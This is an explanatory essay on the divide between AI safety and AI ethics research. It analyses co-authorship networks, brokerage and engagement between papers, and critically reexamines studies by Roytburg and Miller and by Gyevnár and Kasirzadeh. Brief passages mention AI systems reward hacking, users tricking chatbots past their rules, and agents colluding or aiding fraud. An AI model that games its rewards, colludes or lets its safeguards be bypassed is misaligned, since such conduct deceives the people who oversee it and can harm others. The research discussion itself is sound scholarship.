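# Researchers who bridge AI safety and AI ethics: brokers across a structural hole

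## What are the two communities, and what is a broker?

AI safety and AI ethics are two research communities that study how artificial intelligence can do harm. AI safety focuses on the catastrophes that could follow if people misuse advanced systems or fail to control them. AI ethics focuses on fairness, accountability and transparency, and on the harm that systems already in use do to people. The communities have different founders, meeting places and employers, and their members seldom write papers together. A few people work with both communities. Sociologists who study networks call these people brokers, and disagree about whether being a broker helps or hurts a person.

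### Two research communities

Modern work on AI safety began mostly outside computer science departments. The news outlet Transformer, in *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, traces it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute around 2000. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised concern about AI safety with a thought experiment about a machine that makes paperclips at everyone's expense, and in 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded a centre for the subject at Berkeley. David Krueger, an AI professor, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics thought this work "very fringe".

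In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) credit a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, with giving the field an engineering agenda. It listed five problems: preventing a system from doing damage on the way to its goal; preventing "reward hacking", where a system scores well without doing the task; supervising a system whose work takes a lot of effort to check; letting a system learn by trial and error without dangerous trials; and making a system behave well in conditions unlike those of its training. Much of the field's money and many of its recruits came through effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that looks for the causes where a donation or a career does the most good. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues argue that several overlapping groups have merged into a single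 community with its own values and ways of producing knowledge, held together by web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions.

AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) therefore had to take part of its sample of safety papers from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. Safety researchers publish at general machine learning conferences, as preprints, or as posts on the forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Many work at AI companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and others at non-profits such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a funder with roots in effective altruism, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, according to Transformer, which is itself funded mainly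 by Coefficient. Government money overtook philanthropy as the largest source of funding in about 2023, according to *A genealogy of AI safety*, an analysis on LessWrong.

AI ethics grew out of older studies of technology and society, and it gathered pace once systems in real use began to do visible harm, as Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues recount in *Studying People to Study AI* (2026). For example, in 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial face-analysis programs made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed that an algorithm used in American health care referred too few Black patients for extra help. The field still cites both findings. Researchers in this tradition ask whose data trained the system, who answers for a wrong decision, and whether the person affected can understand it. According to Roytburg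 and Miller, safety researchers tend to attribute a failure to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers tend to attribute it to institutions that carry old inequalities into new systems.

The ethics side has two main conferences of its own, FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (AI, ethics and society). *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) records that both first met in February 2018. Many attendees work at universities. Others work at independent institutes such as the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), where a sociologist directs the research, or the AI Now Institute, which takes no money from corporate donors. Technology companies have also had ethics teams, including a Microsoft Research group where Gebru was a postdoctoral researcher.

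Roytburg and Miller name a standing complaint that each community has about the other. Ethics researchers make the "Distraction Argument", that attention to unlikely future catastrophes draws money, talent and regulators away from harm that is happening now, mostly to people with little power. Remarks by prominent figures have intensified this complaint. When asked about the risks that Gebru had written about, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that machines overtaking humans were "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". Safety researchers make the "Scoping Argument", that ethics researchers call for justice or inclusion in terms too general for an engineer to build anything from.

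The newest figures on the complaint about distraction come from *Whose Safety?* (2026), in which Silva and Serena Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety's share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking that of ethics. Because the conferences nearly tripled in size, the number of safety papers rose from roughly 35 a year to about 1,300. Safety could have overtaken ethics without taking anything from it, however. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, against 78% of the ethics papers. Some of that gap follows from the sorting rule, because they defined ethics papers as research on harm to people and groups and put every paper in exactly one class, even if it dealt with both agendas. The evidence from the job market is also mixed. Donig, in *The Structural Failures Thwarting Responsible AI Development*,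 found that ethics roles fell from 58% of "Responsible Tech" jobs in 2021 to 8% in 2025, but the roles that multiplied in their place were in regulatory compliance, not alignment research.

The complaint about vagueness doesn't fit the ethics side's main conference well. In *Four Years of FAccT*, Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022) read its papers from 2018 to 2021 and found, if anything, too much mathematics, with quantitative work on fairness crowding out policy and governance. Yet the members they surveyed thought the research had had less practical effect than it should have. Only 60 of the 918 people they contacted replied, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that a lack of mathematics was not what kept the work from being used.

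### How far the labels hold

"Safety" and "ethics" are rough labels. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider the simplest definition, that a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Nearly all of AI ethics would then be safety research, and they argue that this definition clashes with how safety researchers and organisations think and talk about their field. "Ethics" is also imprecise, since some of the best-known moral philosophers who write about AI are concerned mainly with the far future and sit on the safety side. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers and sorted them into technical, sociotechnical, governance and normative work rather than safety and ethics. They recruited mainly through the conference of a recent body that uses both labels, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. AI Now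 lists a senior advisor for "Safety and Security".

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, in *Views on AI Aren't Binary* (2024), go further and argue that the picture of two camps is false. They start from an open letter of March 2023 in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. Some of the angriest replies came from people who also worked on the dangers of AI and thought the letter neglected harm already under way. The press portrayed the disagreement as a feud. But *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), the fuller version of the argument, sets out many separate questions on which people disagree, such as whether uncontrollable AI could end humanity, whether machines will soon do most paid work, whether "intelligence" is a quantity at all, and whether companies profit from talk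 of extinction. Somebody can fear extinction and also think that companies profit from the fear. According to the essay, people's answers do tend to follow the familiar divide, but many people hold a combination that fits neither stereotype, and people on the political left and right are found on both sides of the extinction question.

This seems right about opinions, with one large exception that the essay itself points out. The communities do disagree about how likely it is that someone will build a system nobody can control, and many of their other disagreements follow from that. The claim is much less informative about who works with whom. The network could be divided even if opinions varied gradually from person to person, because people could still choose colleagues from a familiar circle. Roytburg and Miller found that more than four in five collaborations stay inside one community.

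By late 2026, AI safety and AI ethics are only two of several factions in American AI politics. Kate Gage, who directs the Higher Ground Institute, describes six in *AI Factions*, a regularly updated guide with figures from September 2026. According to her glossary, "safety" means extinction risk to the safety faction, bias and discrimination to the ethics faction, and the protection of children to Donald Trump's populist base, while the technology industry's right wing sees it as a cover for rules that favour incumbents. Gage places the safety and ethics camps among the "internal fights" of the left, where they compete for regulators' attention, and judges that neither has any power in the current White House. The guide is one person's account of American politics, and research communities may not divide along the same lines.

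### A network of nine people

A small hypothetical example helps explain the vocabulary of brokerage. There are four safety researchers, A, B, C and D, each of whom has written a paper with each of the others. Four ethics researchers, P, Q, R and S, have done the same among themselves. A ninth person, M, has written with A and B and with P and Q. None of the four safety researchers has written with any of the four ethics researchers.

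A *tie* is a relation between two people in a network, here a joint paper. A *group* is a set of people who work in the same field. A group has *closure* when nearly all its members have ties to one another, and in both foursomes every member has a tie to every other. Krueger once listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities give for staying away from the usual conferences, and one of them describes closure: "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." A *structural hole* is the sociologist Ronald Burt's term for a gap between groups whose members have few or no ties to each other. There is one between the foursomes, since none of the sixteen possible pairs of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher has a joint paper. M, who has ties on both sides of the hole, is the *broker*.

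One way to measure how much depends on M is to count shortest paths, the chains of ties that connect two people in the fewest steps. A reaches P in two steps, through M. C and R have never worked with M, but every shortest path between them also runs through M. There are four such paths, each taking four steps, from C to A or B, then to M, then to P or Q, and finally to R.

*Betweenness* is the share of shortest paths between other people that run through a given person. Each pair of people counts once, so if a pair has several equally short paths, each path counts as a fraction. The eight people other than M form 28 pairs. Twelve of these pairs are co-authors in the same group, and the other sixteen are cross-group pairs connected only through M, so M's betweenness is 16 out of 28, or 57%. A lies on half of the shortest paths from C and D to M and the ethics group. Those paths connect ten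 pairs, so A's betweenness is 5 out of 28, or 18%. C's betweenness is zero because C's co-authors have all written with each other.

If C and R now write one paper together, M's betweenness falls from 57% to 24%, even though M has kept all the same ties. This happens because many of the cross-group pairs now have a route through C and R that is shorter or just as short. A single new collaboration between other people can therefore cut a broker's betweenness by more than half.

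The result also depends on what one counts as a tie. Researchers use joint papers because they leave a public record, but these miss many ties, since two people with no joint paper may talk every day. Transformer describes a safety community where colleagues share funders, offices and sometimes homes, and where much of the writing never reaches a conference.

### What "bridge" can mean

People who write about the divide often use the word "bridge", but it has too many meanings. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish between bridging communities, worldviews and research problems. They study only the research problems because they think the communities need fieldwork by sociologists and anthropologists. For individual researchers, it is more important to distinguish between holding a position in a network, acting as a go-between, and writing about both agendas.

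M's betweenness of 57% measures M's position in the network. It doesn't show whether M ever carried an idea from A to P. The figure would be the same even if M were a statistician who helped a safety team with its experiments one year and an ethics team with an audit the next, and never told either team about the other.

*Brokering* is the act of passing on ideas, translating or combining them, or introducing people. It doesn't require joint papers. In 2023, some people organised informal sessions alongside FAccT and the workshop of Russell's centre at Berkeley so that members of the two communities could talk. Organising such a session is brokering, even if it doesn't appear in a co-authorship network.

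A philosopher who writes alone about both extinction and discrimination covers both agendas but gains no ties from that work. Roytburg and Miller measure subject matter and ties separately. They label authors by the keywords in their papers and work out their positions in the network from who wrote with whom. Of the authors with at least two papers in their data, 51% matched keywords from both fields, a far larger group than the few through whom most of the paths between the communities run. Sociotechnical safety research, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it, often spans both agendas, but its authors don't necessarily span both communities.

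A person can do any one of these things without the others, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the rest. People who stand between the communities may gain influence, because they hear early what each side knows and each side needs them to reach the other. They may instead end up on the margins of both, because each side judges them by its own standards and doubts their loyalty.

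## Who connects the two communities through joint papers?

The study by Roytburg and Miller, which first appeared in December 2025, is the largest count of the joint papers that link AI safety and AI ethics. People usually cite its findings that more than four in five collaborations stay inside one community and that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the communities. Both findings need careful reading, because a good part of what they measure would appear in almost any network of co-authors.

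### Building the network

Roytburg and Miller started from the 102,329 papers that twelve conference series published between 2020 and 2025. Four of the series cover AI and machine learning in general and five cover language processing. The other three are FAccT, AIES and SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. The 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two of the biggest conferences, are missing because the proceedings were not yet complete.

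They filtered this collection twice. First they searched for 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" and "scalable oversight", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias" and "predictive policing". On a test set of 225 papers whose subject they already knew, the keywords caught 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but the false-positive rates were 41% and 56%. They therefore used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge from the title and abstract whether safety or ethics was the main topic of each of the 11,831 papers that passed the keyword search. This left 6,442 papers. Two people checked a sample of 120 of the model's decisions and closely agreed with them.

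Each paper's score is the share of its matched keywords that came from the safety list. A score of 1 makes a paper "pure safety", a score of 0 makes it "pure ethics", and anything in between makes it "mixed". This gives 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and 609 mixed papers (9.5% of the total). Each author's score is calculated the same way from all their papers together. The network excludes authors with only one paper. Of the 4,564 who remain, 1,233 are pure safety, 1,003 are pure ethics and 2,328 are mixed.

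Only 9.5% of papers are mixed, but 51% of these authors are. A *mixed author* has written either a mixed paper or at least one safety paper and one ethics paper, so the label becomes more likely with every paper a person writes. Of the 16,126 authors with a single paper, only 9% are mixed. If papers were assigned at random, about 59% of people with two papers would be mixed, and more of those with three. The actual figure of 51% points to some specialisation, but a modest amount for two communities that are said not to talk to each other.

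The labels are also loose. The safety list includes "explainability", "testing" and "validation", and the ethics list includes "transparency", "copyright" and "misinformation". A paper on stopping a chatbot from spreading misinformation could match both lists even if its authors had never read anything from either community. The instructions to the language model also use "safety" broadly, since their example of a safety paper is a method that makes a model less likely to produce harmful content. Many of the "safety" authors may have little to do with the community that worries about catastrophe, and people in that community who publish only on web forums don't appear at all.

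### How far authors keep to their own side

*Homophily* is the share of ties that join people of the same group. In the nine-person network, twelve ties join people in the same foursome and M has the other four. If M's ties count as leaving a group, homophily is 12 out of 16, or 75%. If M counts as mixed and is left out, it is 12 out of 12, or 100%.

A homophily figure means little without a comparison, because some ties would join people of the same group by chance. *Homophily in Complex Networks* (2025), a survey of the available measures, makes this point about the simplest ones, whose expected value depends on group sizes. Researchers make the comparison with a *null model*, a randomised version of the network. Roytburg and Miller used two. The first keeps every tie in place but assigns the labels "safety" and "ethics" to authors at random. In the small example, a person's co-author would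 then have the same label three times in seven, so homophily among the eight would average 43% instead of 100%. The second rewires the ties, so that each author has new partners but the same number of ties. According to *A guide to choosing and implementing reference models for social network analysis* (2020), rewiring tests whether the arrangement of ties differs from what chance could produce with group sizes fixed.

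In the real network, homophily (the share of ties that joined two authors from the same community) was 83.1%. Of the ties that involved a safety author, 73.5% were with another safety author. Of those that involved an ethics author, 68.2% were with another ethics author. All three percentages were higher than each null model would plausibly produce, based on 1,000 runs per model.

The overall figure is higher than the figure for either group because a tie between a safety author and an ethics author counts against both groups, but only once in the total. If there were 100 such cross ties, there would be 277 ties between safety authors, since 277 out of 377 is 73.5%, and 214 between ethics authors, since 214 out of 314 is 68.2%. Together, 491 of the 591 ties would be inside a community, or 83.1%, which is the published figure. The same arithmetic reproduces, to within rounding, all ten sets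 of homophily figures that Roytburg and Miller give for authors and for papers.

The sum works only if the network has two kinds of author and ties to mixed authors aren't counted separately. This suggests that the 83.1% was calculated without treating mixed authors as their own group. The simplest explanation would be that only ties between pure authors count, and Roytburg and Miller do describe the 83.1% as collaborations between people "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics". That would leave out 2,328 of the 4,564 authors, including those most likely to be brokers.

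But this explanation conflicts with the definition of "pure". A pure safety author's papers all match only safety keywords, and a pure ethics author's papers all match only ethics keywords. The two can't have a joint paper, because it would make at least one of them mixed. Under a strict reading of the definition, homophily among pure authors would therefore always be 100%. Roytburg and Miller must have used looser labels for this measure, perhaps by placing each author on the side with more keyword matches, but they don't explain how they assigned them. Whichever labels they used, the most often quoted number can't show how mixed authors fit in.

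If people chose co-authors without regard to community, about 50% of ties would be within the same community, compared with the 83% observed. Two people picked at random from the 1,233 pure safety and 1,003 pure ethics authors belong to the same side 50.5% of the time. A calculation from the number of ties on each side, which doesn't depend on how Roytburg and Miller handled mixed authors, gives 50.6%. Ties between the communities make up 17% of the total, about a third of the 49% expected by chance.

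Even that comparison exaggerates the divide, because the authors' labels come from the same papers that connect them. A joint paper's keywords count towards each co-author's score, which moves them towards the same side. Suppose every author has two papers, a coin toss decides whether each paper is about safety or ethics, and authors with one of each go to whichever side has more keyword matches. Co-authors who share one paper would then land on the same side at least five times in eight, and those who share both always would. Homophily would be well above 50% even if there were no communities. Shuffling the authors' labels doesn't correct for this, because the scores have already been calculated by then. A fairer test would shuffle the papers' labels and then recalculate the authors' labels. Until somebody does that, 83.1% is good evidence that co-authors tend to write about the same things,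 but weaker evidence that people avoid the other community.

Roytburg and Miller also built a network of papers, in which two papers are linked if they share an author. Homophily was lower there, at 71.2%. The two networks can be compared using nominal assortativity, which is homophily minus the share expected by chance, divided by the largest possible excess over chance. It is 0 when links form at random and 1 when the groups are completely separate. It is about 0.66 for the author network and 0.40 for the paper network, calculated from the published figures.

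*On the inadequacy of nominal assortativity for assessing homophily in networks* (2022) argues that a single assortativity number like this one hides differences between groups, as it does here. When papers are divided into just these two groups, 61.6% of ethics papers' shared-author links go to other ethics papers, but only 46.5% of safety papers' links go to other safety papers. Slightly more than half of safety papers' links therefore go to ethics papers, partly because ethics papers have more links in total. Still, this suggests that safety research is not closed off from ethics research, at least at these conferences.

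The split between safety and ethics may be no deeper than the split in AI research between universities and companies. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, studied about 127,000 AI preprints from 2021 to 2025. They compared the share of papers with both university and company authors with the share that random teams of the same sizes would produce. In most months the ratio was between 0.23 and 0.37, or between 0.33 and 0.47 after they estimated missing affiliations. The ratio for cross ties between safety and ethics, about 0.34, is in the same range. The comparison is rough, because Maganur and Kejriwal counted papers while Roytburg and Miller counted pairs of people, and because the topic of a joint paper can affect its authors' keyword labels but not who employs them.

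### The few authors in the middle

Roytburg and Miller's second main finding concerns brokers more directly. They ranked authors by number of ties, took the top 1% (about 46 of 4,564), and calculated what share of the shortest paths between a safety author and an ethics author runs through at least one of them. They then removed the best-connected authors in batches and recalculated the shares.

| Authors removed | Top 1%: real network | Top 1%: labels shuffled | Top 1%: ties rewired | Top 5%: real network | Top 5%: labels shuffled | Top 5%: ties rewired |
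|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| 50 | 13.2% | 14.1% | 3.6% | 84.9% | 82.5% | 63.4% |
| 100 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| 150 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 64.3% | 59.8% | 28.9% |
| 200 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

The top row matters most. When the ties are random and only the number of ties per author is real, the top 1% still carry 38.3% of the paths, simply because some people have far more co-authors than others. When the ties are real and the "safety" and "ethics" labels are random, the top 1%, a few dozen people, carry 52.9% of the paths between the groups. The true labels raise that share by only five percentage points.

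In the small example, M carries all the paths between the two groups of four. If the labels of the other eight people are assigned at random, M carries only 57% of the paths between people with different labels, because many of those pairs are direct co-authors. A drop that large indicates a real bottleneck between two groups. The drop for the busiest authors is much smaller, from 58.0% to 52.9%, which suggests that they connect researchers throughout the network and link safety to ethics as a result.

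Five points is a slight underestimate, because the shuffled network used for comparison includes some true safety–ethics pairs. If the shuffling involved only pure authors, about half of the pairs would be true safety–ethics pairs, and the top 1% would carry roughly 48% of the paths inside communities, ten points below their 58% share of the paths between them. Roytburg and Miller's tests show that chance is an unlikely explanation for this difference, but it is much smaller than the 58% that readers tend to attribute to the divide.

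Concentration of this sort is normal in science. In *Who is the best connected scientist?*, Newman studied networks of co-authors in physics, biomedicine and computer science from the late 1990s, and found that on average 64% of a scientist's shortest paths to other scientists run through a single collaborator. Such concentration can therefore arise without a division into hostile camps.

The zeros in the table are the share of shortest paths between the communities that run through the original top 1%. After 100 removals, nobody in that group is left in the network, so the share is zero, as it is in both null models. These zeros have caused the most confusion. A Substack essay by bradleclerc, in *Closing the Gap*, misreads them in a typical way, reporting that once the top 1% are gone, connectivity between the communities drops to zero and leaves them "completely disconnected". In fact,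 paths between the communities remain after the same 100 removals, and the top 5% carry 81.8% of the shortest ones. If the top 1% are 46 people, their share should already be zero after 50 removals, but it is 13.2% in the table. The group may have been somewhat larger than 1% of the network.

In Roytburg and Miller's figures for the top 5%, the share falls less in the real network than in either null model. Over 200 removals, it falls by 37 points in the real network, 39 points with shuffled labels and 59 points with rewired ties. Their wording encourages the misreading, because they write that the most central paths "vanish entirely" and that the fall "far outpaces the decay in our null models". In any case, a falling share can simply mean that the paths now run through other people. Showing that the connection is fragile would require counting how many safety–ethics pairs lose all contact,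 or measuring how much longer their paths become, and Roytburg and Miller report neither.

Losing the best-connected researchers would probably do some damage. *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, a classic paper on networks that depend on a few hubs, reports that removing the best-connected 5% of points doubled the typical distance between the rest. But this happens to any network with hubs, whether or not it has a structural hole.

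Homophily gives better evidence that the most connected authors do some bridging. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 authors with the most ties, about 9% of the network, homophily among the rest rose from 83.1% to 90.7%, so the share of ties that cross between the communities fell from 17% to 9%. The removed authors therefore had a disproportionate share of the cross ties as well as of ties in general.

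### How far apart a typical pair is

Roytburg and Miller also measured how many pairs of authors can reach each other within a given number of steps, where each step is a joint paper.

| Steps | Safety–safety pairs | Ethics–ethics pairs | Safety–ethics pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

At three steps, pairs from different communities are the least connected, as expected if the communities were separate. But at five steps, an ethics researcher is more likely to reach a random safety researcher than another random ethics researcher. By seven steps, the gap between safety–ethics pairs and the average for pairs within a community is one percentage point, too small to distinguish from chance.

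Ethics researchers therefore seem to be scattered, so some of the distance between the two communities is distance among ethics researchers themselves. One possible reason for the scatter is that they write in smaller teams, which create fewer ties. The data contain about 3.4 pure safety authors for each pure safety paper, compared with 2.5 on the ethics side.

Roytburg and Miller instead emphasise a comparison with shuffled labels, under which 21.5% of safety–ethics pairs would be within five steps, compared with the real figure of 16.9%. But the 21.5% seems to include mixed authors, who are better connected than the rest. Averaging the three real rates for pure authors, weighted by the number of pairs of each kind, gives 18.6%. On that calculation, the divide accounts for less than two points of the 4.6-point gap, and the rest comes from pure authors having fewer connections to anybody.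 The low rates in general are not unusual either. In Newman's computer science network, connected pairs of authors were 9.7 steps apart on average, and more than 40% of authors were outside the main connected part.

### Who the connectors might be

Roytburg and Miller don't name any connectors. Under their method, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can't share a paper, so every path between the two must pass through at least one mixed author. All the brokers between pure authors are therefore mixed, but most mixed authors needn't be important brokers, since there are 2,328 mixed authors and only about 46 people in the top 1%.

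Many people in that top 1% may owe their place to long author lists. A paper with 50 authors gives each of them 49 ties, so two such papers could give someone more ties than a career of two-author papers. Roytburg and Miller gave more weight to pairs with several joint papers, but did not adjust for the number of authors on each paper. Ranking people by ties also misses some brokers. In the astrophysics network that Newman studied, only four of the ten people with the most co-authors were also among the ten with the highest betweenness, and the person with the most papers was in neither group.

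Others are probably supervisors. *Betweenness Centrality as a Driver of Preferential Attachment* (2011) followed researchers who studied steel structures from 1999 to 2009 and concluded that authors with high betweenness "seem to be supervisors", because they publish both with colleagues and with their own students. In AI, a professor might have one student who studies gender bias in translation and another who studies how users trick chatbots into breaking their rules. If the professor co-authors a paper with each, the students and all their co-authors are connected through the professor, who becomes a mixed author and perhaps a very central one. As with M, the joint papers don't show whether the professor ever passed an idea from one student to the other.

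Being a connector can also help an author become a stronger one. In the steel network, authors with high betweenness later attracted more new co-authors than authors who simply had many ties. Some of today's connectors may have had large laboratories before the two communities had names.

A better search for brokers would combine betweenness with a measure of how evenly a person's papers are spread across fields. *A Graph Approach to the Academic Publishing Network* (2026) does this for a network of nearly 50,000 authors, looking for people who score high on both. It measures the spread by entropy, which is zero if all of a person's papers are in one field and highest if they are evenly divided. With two fields, someone with five safety papers and five ethics papers scores 1, and someone with nine and one scores 0.47. A busy safety researcher who once joined a fairness paper would then rank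 below someone who divides their time between the two fields. The resulting list would be short enough to ask the people on it whether they act as brokers.

Anyone can now try this, because Roytburg and Miller link to their code and filtered data in the final version of the study, published on 15 July 2026 in the conference proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. The results are the same as in the preprint. They dropped the appendices, which contain the keyword lists and each community's reachability rates, and cut a sentence from the abstract about dependence on "a handful of critical brokers". The abstract still attributes more than 85% of bridging connections to 5% of papers, although the results are about 5% of authors, roughly 228 people.

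A smaller study gives some idea of what kind of person connects a research network, though it covers a different gap from the one between AI safety and AI ethics. In 2026, a group of social science doctoral students collected 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025, choosing them by hand from reading lists, forums and the work of well-known researchers. The papers had 1,815 authors, over 95% of whom belonged to one connected network. The students gave less weight to ties between co-authors on papers with more authors, so that long author lists wouldn't dominate. A tie from a 50-author paper counted for a seventh as much as one from a two-author paper.

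Authors with more than one affiliation across their papers made up less than 10% of all authors but more than 60% of those above the 75th percentile for betweenness. Most had moved between universities and other employers in mid-career, rather than as graduate students taking a job after their first papers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each produced more papers than any university, but universities were far more central. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a conference abstract from August 2026 that appears to describe the same project, concludes that researchers with "hybrid credentials" connect universities and companies.

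Part of this pattern is built into the method, as it is in Roytburg and Miller's study. An author with a single paper has a betweenness of zero, because all of that author's co-authors are also co-authors of each other, and has little chance to show a second affiliation. Productive people will therefore tend to be more central and to have more affiliations. By the students' own figures, if fewer than 182 people had several affiliations and they made up over 60% of the group above the 75th percentile, that group had at most about 300 members. A full quarter would contain about 450, and the group is probably smaller because most authors are tied at zero. The affiliations are uncertain too, since fellowship programmes often pair trainees with mentors from elsewhere, and a trainee may list a university that had no part in the work.

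Even so, the finding about mid-career movers suggests that researchers can become connectors without supervising students. Someone who changes employer keeps old co-authors and gains new ones. If the same happens between safety and ethics, the connectors would include people who trained or worked in one community and then took a job in the other. The 200 papers aren't enough to test this, because they all come from the safety side.

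## How often do papers engage with the other side's arguments?

Researchers who never write a paper together may still respond to each other's work, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for such responses in the papers themselves. For the October 2026 version of their study, they used a language model to score how much each of 3,536 papers engaged with the other field's arguments. 95.4% of the papers hardly did so at all. Only 59 papers (1.7%) discussed the other field's positions and also combined the concerns of both fields. An earlier version of the study compared the two fields' topics but did not score individual papers in this way.

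The ethics half of the collection is everything that FAccT (942 papers) and AIES (833) published from 2018 onwards. Choosing papers for the safety half required more judgement. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh started with peer-reviewed papers they had gathered for an earlier survey and added papers and preprints from 35 laboratories and from individual researchers, for a total of 1,780. The laboratories include Redwood Research and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but also Meta, Google Research and a robotics group at Princeton. The full text was unavailable for 19 of the collection's 3,555 papers.

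### The two scales

Each paper received one score for engagement and another for integration.

| Score | Engagement | Integration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never addresses the other field | Stays inside one field, or treats the other only as an opponent |
| 2 | Names or cites the other field in passing | Uses topics or techniques from both fields, but only in passing or as a method |
| 3 | Discusses the other field's positions, or the tension between the fields, as a major thread | Argues that the two fields' concerns are connected |
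| 4 | Makes those positions or that tension its central topic | Builds a joint definition, method or policy proposal that serves both fields |

The scores are independent, so a polemic against the other field could get 4 for engagement and 1 for integration.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh chose GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, as the judge partly because it is cheap to run on thousands of papers. It read each paper in full and gave its scores with a short rationale and up to three supporting quotations. Under its instructions, an ethics paper gets 1 for engagement if it never addresses safety researchers' positions, even if it is about alignment. Combining a fairness metric with a technique for making models robust doesn't by itself count as integrating the fields.

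Human coders then checked 272 of the papers. The measure of agreement was kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was a mediocre 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the coders had seen the model's rationale. The increase suggests that the coders often found the model's reasons persuasive, but once they had read those reasons, their scores were no longer an independent check on the model's.

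The lower figures are therefore the better measure of the scores' reliability, and they matter most for the rare categories. If just 1% of the papers the model classified as disengaged were actually bridging papers, the true number of bridging papers would be about 93 instead of 59.

### Four modes of engagement

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use the two scores to sort papers into four modes.

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share |
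|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 95.4% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 2.0% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.7% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 0.9% |

*Disengagement* covers papers with no substantial discussion of the other field. For example, the collection includes a FAccT paper on measuring the carbon emissions of AI in the cloud, and such a paper belongs here unless it discusses AI safety.

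*Compartmentalised coexistence* means that a paper covers both fields' concerns without engaging with the other field's arguments. For example, a paper might propose inspecting AI companies for both discrimination and dangerous capabilities, but ignore the dispute over which deserves more of the inspectors' time.

*Radical confrontation* means trying to discredit the other field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's example is *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, a 2022 FAccT paper by Raji, Kumar and colleagues. It draws on 283 cases where an AI product failed and argues that even critics of AI wrongly assume that the technology works. Raji and colleagues call the fear of losing control of a very intelligent system "extremely premature", because it presumes that the industry can already get AI to carry out any clearly stated objective. That argument is weaker now than in 2022, because systems have become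 far more capable.

The paper is an odd example of confrontation, however, because it criticizes the alignment problem in only one paragraph, and the same section makes the same complaint about ethics guidelines, fairness research and demands for explainable AI. One paragraph on the other field looks more like a 2 for engagement than a 3. Some of the 32 confrontational papers may also be mainly criticizing something other than the opposing field.

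*Critical bridging* means engaging with the other field's positions and combining the concerns of both fields, while being open about real disagreements. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh name *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) as one example. Kapoor and colleagues ask who will control the AI agents that search, shop and send messages for people. They expect that, by default, large platform companies will control these agents and use them for closer surveillance and subtler manipulation, which are familiar concerns in AI ethics. They propose agents that work only for their users, but this requires progress on alignment, because nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an agent stays loyal to its user.

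Kapoor and colleagues also discuss where the two sets of concerns conflict. Companies can use alignment techniques to restrict what users do, so a safer agent may also give companies more control over users. But an agent that answers only to its user may help that user commit fraud or develop weapons, and large numbers of such agents could collude or fail together. Kapoor and colleagues propose credentials that identify each agent and clearing houses that monitor transactions between agents, but they accept that user-controlled agents would not solve misuse and might embolden malicious people.

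A second example, from the ethics side, is Varshney's *Decolonial AI Alignment* (2023), which takes up alignment, a central safety problem, and questions whose values a solution should contain. It argues that current methods centre Western philosophy and treat one moral outlook as absolute. It proposes an approach based on Hindu traditions of debate about right conduct, and sketches the technology that could put it into practice.

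### Which field confronts and which field bridges

Confrontation accounts for 26 ethics papers (1.48%) and 6 safety papers (0.34%). Bridging accounts for 21 ethics papers (1.19%) and 38 safety papers (2.14%). Coexistence is also more common in safety papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the fields using Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability that chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven. That probability is below 0.1% for confrontation and about 4% for bridging. The difference in bridging would miss the usual 5% threshold if the model had wrongly included just two of the 38 safety papers.

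Safety papers bridge the two fields more often than ethics papers do, mainly because more of them mention the other field. About 40% of safety papers mention AI ethics, while about 25% of ethics papers mention AI safety. Among the papers that mention the other field, the bridging rates are similar, at 5.4% for safety and 4.8% for ethics.

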